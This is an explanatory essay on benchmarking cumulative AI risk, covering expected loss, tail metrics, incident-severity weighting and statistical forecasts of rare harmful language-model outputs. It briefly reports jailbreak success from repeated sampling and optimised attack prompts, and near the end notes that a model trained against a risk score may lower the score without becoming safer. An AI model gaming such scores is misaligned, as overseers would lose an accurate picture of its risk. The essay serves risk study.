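# Measuring and comparing cumulative AI risk: expected loss, tail metrics and how to validate them

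## What cumulative AI risk is and what a benchmark of it compares

Cumulative AI risk is the total harm that AI systems may cause over a stated period, across all the people, organisations and tasks that use them. A benchmark of cumulative AI risk estimates that total under two or more ways of deploying AI, possibly including no AI, and compares the results in one or a few figures. The idea is new in this field. Perrier (2025) wrote of "benchmarking cumulative AI risk" in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, which simulates a delivery business with and without AI. The tools are much older and come mostly from insurance, finance and reliability engineering, where people have long had to compare frequent small losses with rare ruinous ones.

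### The basic terms, built on one deployment

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, for its customer-service chat and lets it issue refunds. Sometimes the agent refunds a customer who was owed nothing. *Loss* means the amount of harm in a stated unit over a stated period. Here, it could be the dollars the retailer wrongly refunds in a year.

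Measuring cumulative AI risk requires deciding whose losses count. In the OECD's AI incident database, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes a car dealership that honoured its chatbot's mistaken offer to a customer. The entry lists financial and emotional harm to the customer, while the dealership's own accounts would show the cost of honouring the offer. Adding the customer's financial harm to the dealership's payment would count the same money twice.

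*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which harm could occur. If the retailer's agent holds a million conversations a year and one in ten includes a refund request, the exposure for wrong refunds is 100,000 a year. Multiplying the error rate per refund request by the full million overstates the loss tenfold.

A *deployment context* is a setting in which people use an AI system, including its users, tools, safeguards and stakes. If the retailer requires a human to approve every refund above $50, the context and the loss change even though the model stays the same. The agent could still cause losses if it had no power to pay. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, as Fortune recounted.

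Suppose that in an ordinary year the agent makes 500 wrong refunds averaging $40, for a loss of $20,000. Suppose there is also a 3% chance each year that somebody finds a wording that makes the agent refund anything, posts it online, and costs the retailer $2 million before anyone notices. The *loss distribution* gives the probability of each possible size of loss, here 97% for about $20,000 and 3% for about $2 million. The *horizon* is the length of the period over which losses are counted. The retailer will probably escape the bad event over one year, but over ten years the chance of at least one is about 26% if the years are independent. *Aggregate loss* is the total over all deployment contexts in one period, so if the same firm also runs an agent that pays supplier invoices, the total includes losses from that agent's mistakes.

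A *risk metric* is a rule that turns a loss distribution into one number. For the refund agent, the probability-weighted average loss is about $79,000 a year, and the probability of losing more than $1 million is 3%. Both numbers describe the same distribution, but a manager who saw only one might well decide differently from a manager who saw only the other.

The retailer cannot tell from these figures alone whether the agent is a bad idea, because human staff also grant refunds by mistake. A benchmark therefore compares *scenarios*, which are specified ways of deploying AI or not deploying it, and measures the harm each one adds or avoids relative to a *baseline*, usually the same work without AI.

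### Three meanings of "cumulative"

The retailer's $20,000 loss accumulates over uses. It is the sum of the losses from each conversation, and no single $40 refund would appear in an incident report. Because the conversations in one deployment are fairly alike, an analyst can often estimate the total adequately by multiplying the failure rate by the number of conversations and the average cost of a failure.

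Harm also accumulates over contexts. An insurer or a regulator may care about the refund agent, a bank's loan assistant and a hospital's booking system together. The total is still a sum, L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ, with one term per context. But the stakes differ between contexts, so a single failure rate is not enough for all of them. Systems that run on the same model may also fail in the same week.

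Cumulative risk can also mean that earlier damage makes later damage worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this idea for human extinction and for declines from which humanity cannot recover. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, such a catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system whose reach extends into every part of society. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each confined at first to one part of the economy or politics. These disruptions interact and weaken society's capacity to recover, until some event triggers a collapse that a more resilient society would have avoided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, also divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and it classes mass unemployment and the concentration of power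 as accumulative.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Years of fabricated media have eroded public trust, AI-driven trading has made markets fragile, and household devices have become entry points for attackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The blackout causes the weakened markets to crash, governments cannot calm people who no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

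A running total of AI losses up to the day before the attack would have included frauds, breaches and trading errors, but it would not have measured how much resilience was left. A plain sum gives each incident a fixed cost, whereas on the accumulative hypothesis the cost depends on what has happened before. Suppose an incident costs $100 when the institutions around it are in good order, and each unrepaired incident raises the cost of the next by 10%. Fifty incidents at the starting cost come to $5,000. With the increase, they come to about $116,000. If people repair the damage between incidents, the same fifty cost $5,000 again. Perrier allows for this by letting the total be any function of the separate losses instead of their sum, but somebody still has to work out what the function is.

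The accumulative hypothesis is hard to use as a basis for measurement because it is complex. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the model is too complex to track or predict, and replies that the complexity makes it more realistic and directs attention to thresholds and warning signs. This defends the hypothesis as a description but does not quantify the risk, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting the thresholds and simulating the feedback to later work.

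Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, contain only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, people notice, organise and reverse course. The payment company Klarna did so on a small scale when, according to Fortune, it backed away from replacing all its human customer-service agents after complaints that its chatbot made things up. The objection is somewhat overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and expects self-correction to weaken over time, not to be absent from the start. Still, the two sides would have to settle whether societies repair damage faster than AI systems add to it. If they do, a plain sum could even exaggerate the long-run harm, because early failures would prompt corrections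 that prevent later ones.

Risk can also build up over time in one person's use of one chatbot, without leading to a collapse. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds it increasingly hard to consider any other. A reviewer who checked each reply separately would find no failures, so a sum over failures would be zero. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test. They do not treat repeated use as harmful in itself, and they cite studies of AI companions in which users reported feeling less lonely after a session. To include such harm, an analyst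 would have to follow people over time and measure how they were affected.

### Scoring answers and estimating losses

AI developers usually use "safety benchmark" to mean a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. For the refund agent, the benchmark might be 1,000 test conversations in which a customer tries to get an undeserved refund, and the score might be the share in which the agent gives in, say 2%. This score is useful for choosing between two models. To estimate its annual loss from the score, the retailer would also need to know how many real customers try this, how much they ask for, and how often it gets the money back.

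A 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks found that few come close to addressing these questions. In 79%, the main or only metric was a proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes, and 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they were meant to uncover. Of the 210, 68% relied on isolated single exchanges with a model, and only 38% tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Nearly all (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the percentages as indications of a trend. More broadly, they argue that nobody has validated the scales, so a drop in a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not show that users suffer half as much harm.

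To show what a link to real use would involve, the reviewers built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The reviewers then weighted the shortfalls by severity and by estimates that 59% of teenagers use the OpenAI product and 3% use the Anthropic one. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. Their figures imply a somewhat smaller burden per conversation for that model, but its total is larger because far more teenagers talk to it. The reviewers offer these numbers as an illustration of possible exposure, not a count of injuries, but the example shows that ranking models by aggregate loss is different from ranking them by quality.

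Moving from exposure to money takes further steps, and skipping one can change the result enormously. Among the meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh distinguishes is the product of probability and consequence, with this example: a 1% chance of wrong medical advice times an average liability claim of $500,000 gives $5,000 per consultation. The product holds only if every piece of wrong advice ends in a claim. The reviewers of the 210 benchmarks put in the missing step when they estimated a year's copyright liability for a medium-sized chatbot service running GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model:

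- the model fails on 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to talk it out of its restrictions;
- about 1% of real queries follow a jailbreak pattern;
- about 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit;
- 1,000 daily users with ten queries each make 3.65 million queries a year;
- a typical court award is $31,591.

Multiplying the five gives roughly $14,000, which the reviewers round to the order of $10,000 a year. Their figure is probably too low as an average, even if every other input is right. The $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few enormous awards pull the ordinary average far above it. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, with the spread the reviewers report, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected liability is nearer $175,000.

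Some critics reject such chains of multiplication for AI altogether because they think failures emerge from how people, institutions and machines interact, not from components with stable failure rates. The reviewers reply that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty and still use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. That seems right, but those engineers have decades of failure records to work from.

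### Systems A and B

Suppose we want to know which of two AI systems is riskier, and nobody disputes their loss estimates. System A causes $10 million of loss every year for certain. System B has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and otherwise causes none. System A could be a fleet of refund agents that steadily loses money. System B could be an agent with authority over a payment network, which works perfectly unless one hidden flaw is exposed.

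Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a pair like A and B as equal, at $10 million a year each. They wrote that a rare large loss and a frequent small one are "clearly not the same thing at all". They defined risk as the full set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Plotted together, the answers form a curve showing the probability of reaching each size of damage, and Kaplan and Garrick held that this curve is the risk. Someone can accept this definition and still not know whether A's curve or B's is worse.

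They also wrote that risk involves both uncertainty and damage. By that definition A carries hardly any risk, because its owner can budget for the $10 million, although people still bear that loss. A company with $200 million in reserve could pay for A for twenty years, whereas one bad year with B would bankrupt it and leave most of the victims without compensation. However, B harms nobody in 99 years out of 100. It would therefore take a long time to compare the two from experience. After ten years of running both, an operator would have paid $100 million for A and, with a probability of about 90%, would have seen no loss from B.

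## Units of harm and harms that cannot be added

Systems A and B were easier to compare because both lost dollars, but most AI systems cause several kinds of harm. A customer-service agent might wrongly refund $40, show one customer another's address, and distress someone closing a dead relative's account. Adding these harms requires a common unit, and the choice of unit affects the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people may accept quite different risks depending on whether they measure harm by quality of life or by lives lost.

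### Why a sum needs meaningful ratios

We can add losses in dollars because they are on a ratio scale, where a $200 loss is twice a $100 loss. Deaths and hours of outage are also on ratio scales, so we can add deaths to deaths and hours to hours. The words "minor", "serious" and "severe" form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. An analyst can replace the words with 1, 2 and 3 and add up the results, but 1, 10 and 100 would preserve the order equally well, so the total depends on which numbers the analyst picks.

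Suppose two systems, C and D, cause these incidents in a year:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 60 | 20 |
| Serious incidents | 10 | 5 |
| Severe incidents | 0 | 2 |
| Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | 80 | 36 |
| Total with weights 1, 10, 100 | 160 | 270 |

With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for minor, serious and severe incidents, C looks more than twice as harmful as D. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, D looks about 70% more harmful than C. If a serious incident counts as ten minor ones, D ranks as more harmful once a severe incident counts as more than 45 minor ones. The three labels provide no basis for deciding whether it should count for that much.

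Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one system has at least as many incidents as the other at "minor or worse", at "serious or worse" and at "severe", then its weighted total is at least as large under any weights that never rank a worse incident below a milder one. C has more incidents that are minor or worse (70 against 27) and more that are serious or worse (10 against 7), but D has more severe ones, so which total is larger depends on the weights.

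Even ranking incidents by severity can involve an unstated judgment about how different kinds of harm compare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, defines "moderate" harm to include both an injury to a person and a material effect on somebody's finances or civil liberties. Anyone who uses this definition to rank incidents is therefore treating these harms as about equally bad.

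### How weights changed the trend for self-driving cars

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated AI incident reports as epidemiologists treat patchy reports of disease. One analysis covered 75 incidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems between July 2014 and February 2025. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media coverage and so misses many minor events. The researchers gave each incident a weight of 1 (negligible), 3 (minor), 10 (substantial) or 50 (severe), and compared the monthly trend in the number of incidents with the trend in the weighted total.

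The number of incidents was flat, with a p-value of 0.775. If there were no underlying trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least as steep as the one observed about 78% of the time. The weighted total rose, but its p-value of 0.078 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. Abraham and colleagues still take the rise as a hint that incidents may be growing more serious, though not more frequent.

The hint is weak because of how the incidents were distributed over the severity levels: 33 were negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe. The three substantial incidents make up 4% of the sample and a sixth of the total weight. One of them is a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, not a crash. None of the known fatal crashes, including Tesla's in 2016 and Uber's in 2018, was labelled "severe". Abraham and colleagues explain that they took severity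 from a field about national-security impact, which probably reflects regulatory or social consequences more than physical injury. Moving those two crashes to "severe" would add more than 90 points, all in the first half of the period, to a total of 180. By a rough calculation, that would turn the upward slope into a slightly downward one.

### Pricing every harm in money

Transport agencies have long needed to compare deaths with dented bumpers, and they do it with prices. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, uses crash costs to judge whether a proposed safety rule is worthwhile. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the benefit that the government assigns to preventing one death. It then values the suffering from each injury as a fraction of that amount:

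| Injury | Fraction of the value of a statistical life |
|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 0.047 |
| Serious | 0.105 |
| Severe | 0.266 |
| Critical | 0.593 |
| Fatal | 1 |

FMCSA also counts medical bills, lost productivity, legal costs, congestion and property damage. In 2023 dollars, the total cost of an average large-truck crash is about $49,000 if nobody is hurt, $327,000 if somebody is injured and $15.2 million if somebody dies.

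These fractions show how much worse one level of injury is than another, which an ordinal scale does not. A serious injury is only two steps above a minor one, but it counts 35 times as much. A critic who thinks 35 is too low can change it and recompute the total, which is an advantage of pricing over a vague overall judgement.

Official prices for harms disagree, and some are missing. Caltrans, California's transport department, compared its own values with federal ones for a 2026 tool that weighs the costs and benefits of road projects. California counts a ton of carbon dioxide as $48 of harm. The federal column lists $0 because Caltrans found no value in the federal guidance. For PM10, a class of airborne particles, California's values run from $116,700 to $566,800 a ton, and the federal value is again $0. A harm with no price therefore adds nothing to the total. An AI benchmark that priced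 refunds and medical bills but not leaked addresses would make the same mistake, and it would favour systems whose harms are hard to price.

Some AI severity scales implicitly equate different kinds of harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of harm, each with a range of deaths, a range of dollar-equivalent damage and a range of lost jobs. The scale in effect treats harms at the same level as about equally bad. The upper limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, so the limit grows 34-fold from the first level to the second and 233-fold from the fifth to the sixth. The designers chose this spacing to give practical bands and to reflect how harm can cascade through society. The scale is a reasonable way to sort scenarios, but it doesn't establish how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, and two harms at the same level can differ enormously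 in size.

### Keeping a separate total for each kind of harm

An analyst who distrusts such prices can keep different harms separate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It produces no composite risk score and never prices non-monetary harm to add it to financial harm. Assessors record possible consequences under twelve headings, including physical safety, privacy, financial loss, discrimination, and dignity and autonomy. For each consequence, they note who would suffer, how badly, for how long and whether the damage could be reversed. They may use averages, including the procedure's formula for expected loss, only for harm measured on a ratio scale, such as dollars or hours of outage. For harm that can only be ranked, they may instead estimate the probability that it reaches a stated level or worse.

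Srivastava's worked example is an invented refund agent that might pay out money without authority or show one customer's data to another. Both harms are moderate, but nobody can undo the disclosure, so it triggers stricter rules about evidence and approval, regardless of its cost in dollars. The agent is also subject to an absolute ban on completing unauthorised refunds, with no exception for savings in staff costs. After safeguards and retesting, there is still no evidence from realistic use that the agent complies with the ban, so the procedure permits only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests.

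This works for deciding whether one system stays within set limits. It helps much less in ranking two systems, because the ranking is clear only if one system is at least as good as the other under all twelve headings. If each heading were a coin toss, that would happen once in 2,048 comparisons. Srivastava acknowledges that refusing to price harms limits how far they can be added together, and that nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves decisions.

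Keeping separate totals for different kinds of harm only postpones pricing them until somebody has to choose between systems. Suppose System E loses $2 million a year more than System F but exposes the medical records of 1,000 fewer people. Anyone who chooses E on these grounds is acting as if preventing one exposure is worth at least $2,000. It may be better to set the price then, when the people choosing can see the break-even figure and ask whether they think preventing an exposure is worth that much.

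### Using only the order of severity

Other researchers have tried to get a number out of ranked harms without assigning distances. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies. Each annotation gives a type of harm and a group that suffered it. Their metric, AIH, works as follows:

1. Rank the affected groups by how serious it is when harm reaches them. The illustrative ranking runs from artists (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9).
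2. For each type of harm, calculate the share of annotations that falls on each group.
3. Going up the ranking, plot the cumulative share of annotations against the rank divided by nine.
4. Take the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 1. A higher value is supposed to mean a more urgent type of harm.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues then randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the ranking, up to five times, and the order of the harm types hardly changed. But when they allowed any ranking of the groups, the score for political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86. Its score of 0.85 is almost the maximum, so its first place depends heavily on the decision to rank government and the general public at the top.

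The metric also brings back the equal steps that it was meant to avoid. Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a linear function of an older index based on average rank. With nine groups, the relation works out as

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / 9.

An average rank treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, as does the "1, 2, 3" coding in Systems C and D. AIH also cannot measure total harm. It uses shares, so the score would stay the same if every incident happened ten times over. This application ranks victims rather than injuries, so a nuisance to the general public counts for more than the death of a worker.

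Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, in which a language model rates each incident for ten kinds of harm. The model gives each kind three ratings from 0 to 5, one each for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

Giudici and colleagues' method extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. For each kind of harm, they made a table of incident counts with five rows, for severity levels 1 to 5, and three columns, for the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. They then took every combination of the five rows and calculated what share of each column it contained. Plotted together, these shares form a solid called a Lorenz zonoid, which is larger when incidents are spread more unevenly across the severity levels. Multidimensional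 versions of the related Gini index, which expresses inequality as a single number, summarise this unevenness.

Environmental harm ranked highest on both of their main indices, scoring 0.461 on the relative distance-Gini. Yet according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1, the level for negligible harm. Environmental harm scores highly because nearly all the incidents are clustered at the bottom of the scale. The formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, whether that rating was "negligible" or "catastrophic".

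Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not necessarily mean greater severity, more incidents or more people affected. But they suggest that the top categories may warrant closer examination when people set priorities, and I see little in the index to support that for environmental harm. When they applied AIH to the direct ratings in the same data, environmental harm came last and malicious content first, which is at least an ordering by severity. An analyst could not tell from either method that the total had doubled. To detect that with only ranked data, it is better to use the plain counts at or above each level, even though they leave pairs like C and D unranked.

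### Counting each harm once

Harms measured in a common unit can be added, but the same harm may be counted twice. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, and the treatment, lost earnings and suffering come to $300,000. A court orders the operator to pay the victim $300,000 in compensation, and a regulator fines the operator $200,000. Leaving aside legal costs, society has lost $300,000, since the compensation and the fine only transfer money. The operator has lost $500,000. Adding the injury, the compensation and the fine gives $800,000, which overstates both society's loss and the operator's.

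To avoid counting a loss twice, an analyst first decides whose losses count, as with the car dealership's chatbot, and then enters each amount in one place. In Srivastava's procedure, a sum already included in a direct loss estimate stays there, and the entry for regulatory consequences only refers to it. The procedure records insurance as a transfer of risk, not as a reduction in harm. FMCSA's list of crash costs likewise includes the cost of administering insurance but not the payouts, which would count the medical bills and repairs again.

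When nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, Srivastava's bounds put the expected total between the larger estimate and the sum of the two. Estimates of $300,000 and $200,000, for example, give an expected total between $300,000 and $500,000. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that one incident can appear under several of its 13 categories, so adding up the category counts gives more incidents than happened. It also warns that a scale for rating single incidents misses diffuse harm, such as job losses spread over many events.

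### Who bears the total

A loss of $10 million could mean that ten million households lose $1 each, or that a hundred households lose $100,000 each. Hardly anyone would call the two equally bad. Economists often allow for this by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of what you own reduces your wellbeing by the same amount whether you are rich or poor. If every household starts with $200,000, the concentrated loss is then about 39% worse than the widely spread one. If the hundred households are poorer than the rest, the gap is wider.

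AIH depends on the rank of the groups harmed rather than on how concentrated the harm is, although Vei and colleagues call it a measure of concentration. If all the harm of some type fell on artists, the lowest-ranked group, AIH would be 0.06. If it all fell on the general public, the harm would be just as concentrated, but AIH would be 0.94. If it were spread evenly over the nine groups, AIH would be 0.50.

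Their underlying counts are more useful for this purpose. Under human rights and civil liberties, for example, 40 annotations concern vulnerable groups and 39 concern users. Measuring burden would also require the size of each group, because 40 incidents among a few thousand people are a much heavier burden than 39 among hundreds of millions.

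## How small failure rates add up over many uses

Once analysts have chosen a unit of harm, they need to estimate how many harms will occur. Even a very low failure rate can produce a large total if people use a system often enough. The calculation is simple, but it requires the failure rate in real use, which developers usually have to infer from far fewer tests than there will be uses.

### Expected harms and the chance of at least one

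Suppose each use of a system causes harm with probability p, and people use it n times. The expected number of harms is

np.

To find the probability of at least one harm, start with the probability of none. A single use is harmless with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, all n uses are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one cause can make many uses fail together, the expected number of harms is still np, but the formula for the probability of at least one harm no longer holds.

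Suppose p, the chance of harm per use, is one in a million. Over a million uses, the expected number of harms is 1, but the probability of at least one is about 63%. The other 37% of the time there are none, and the average is still 1 because two or more harms sometimes occur. Over a billion uses, the expected number is 1,000, and the actual number usually falls between about 940 and 1,060.

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) takes a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and equates the probability of at least one harmful output with the expected number, np, which is 1. That approximation is accurate only when np is far below 1. With these figures, more than a third of days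 would pass without a harmful output.

For a large deployment, the probability of at least one failure is nearly always close to 100%, so it cannot rank two systems. Suppose System G fails once in a million uses and System H once in 100 million:

| Uses | Expected harms, G | Expected harms, H | At least one harm, G | At least one harm, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 63% | 1% |
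| 100 million | 100 | 1 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

At a billion uses, G causes a hundred times as many harms as H, yet both are practically certain to cause at least one. The same happens at a much smaller scale with the retailer's refund agent, which makes 500 wrong refunds in 100,000 requests. Halving that number would halve the money lost, but the chance of at least one wrong refund would still be almost exactly 100%.

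The probability of at least one failure is more useful when a single failure would be intolerable and np is well below 1. If a system has a one-in-100-billion chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, a billion uses give about a 1% chance of disaster, and halving the failure rate would halve that chance.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p after n tests with no failures is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when np is about 3.

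This is a weak guarantee for a widely used system. A rate just under one in a thousand would mean up to 100 wrong refunds in the retailer's 100,000 requests, and up to a million harms in a billion uses. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A developer's test of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of including no such prompts, but ten billion prompts from real users would include roughly 100.

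Developers can also miss failures by asking each question only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models with one billion to about 14 billion parameters. They first collected one answer per request with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 answers per request with it on. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single-answer test. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. The two models tied in the single-answer test, but a persistent attacker could get harmful answers to more of the requests from Llama.

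### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

A test that records only "pass" or "fail" discards information about how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They base their forecasts on each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

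The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. The direct way is to sample many answers. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and keeps very small probabilities distinguishable.
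4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high against each score, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have this "Gumbel tail".

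Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−5. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. If the tail is Gumbel, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 3.5 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 3,000 attempts. For the worst query in a billion, the forecast elicitation probability is about 2%. If the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 2 × 10^−5 instead, that forecast would be about 8%, so a small error in the test can become a much larger error in the forecast.

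Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three properties of a deployment:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It matters most if an attacker can find the best query and repeat it.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It measures how common the reliably dangerous queries are.
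- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harm across all queries, where each query i has its own probability pᵢ of causing harm. It approaches 100% in a large deployment. For ranking systems, the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ is more useful because it gives the expected number of harms.

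### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making that substance. They forecast worst-query risk from sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, they drew queries repeatedly to simulate deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Anthropic released them in 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

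The alternative was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, but its error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were therefore fairly good, but a minority were too inaccurate to be useful.

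Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although there are many ways to phrase the same instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword that would make them useful. They included only substances for which no query in a sample of 100 succeeded more than half the time. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

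The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, since that requires only a somewhat longer line on a logarithmic plot. But the line has to stay straight the whole way, and nobody can check that without running the billions of queries.

### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For user prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The eleven models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the forecast probability for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 test prompts gave a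 forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of only 2,050.

They identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The tail has to stay straight as far as the deployment's worst query, and the test has to include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. A rare kind of query can break the forecast even if the test queries come from the same source as the deployment queries. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. A line fitted to a test without these attacks describes only the ordinary prompts, however carefully the analyst fits it.

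Their analysis may also explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the usual way produces forecasts that are too high on average because of random variation, even if the tail is perfectly straight. The WildChat results show that a developer cannot rely on this bias as a safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its tail is easier to extrapolate. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts when they also tried to change the model as little as possible. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by moving a leak to later in its reply.

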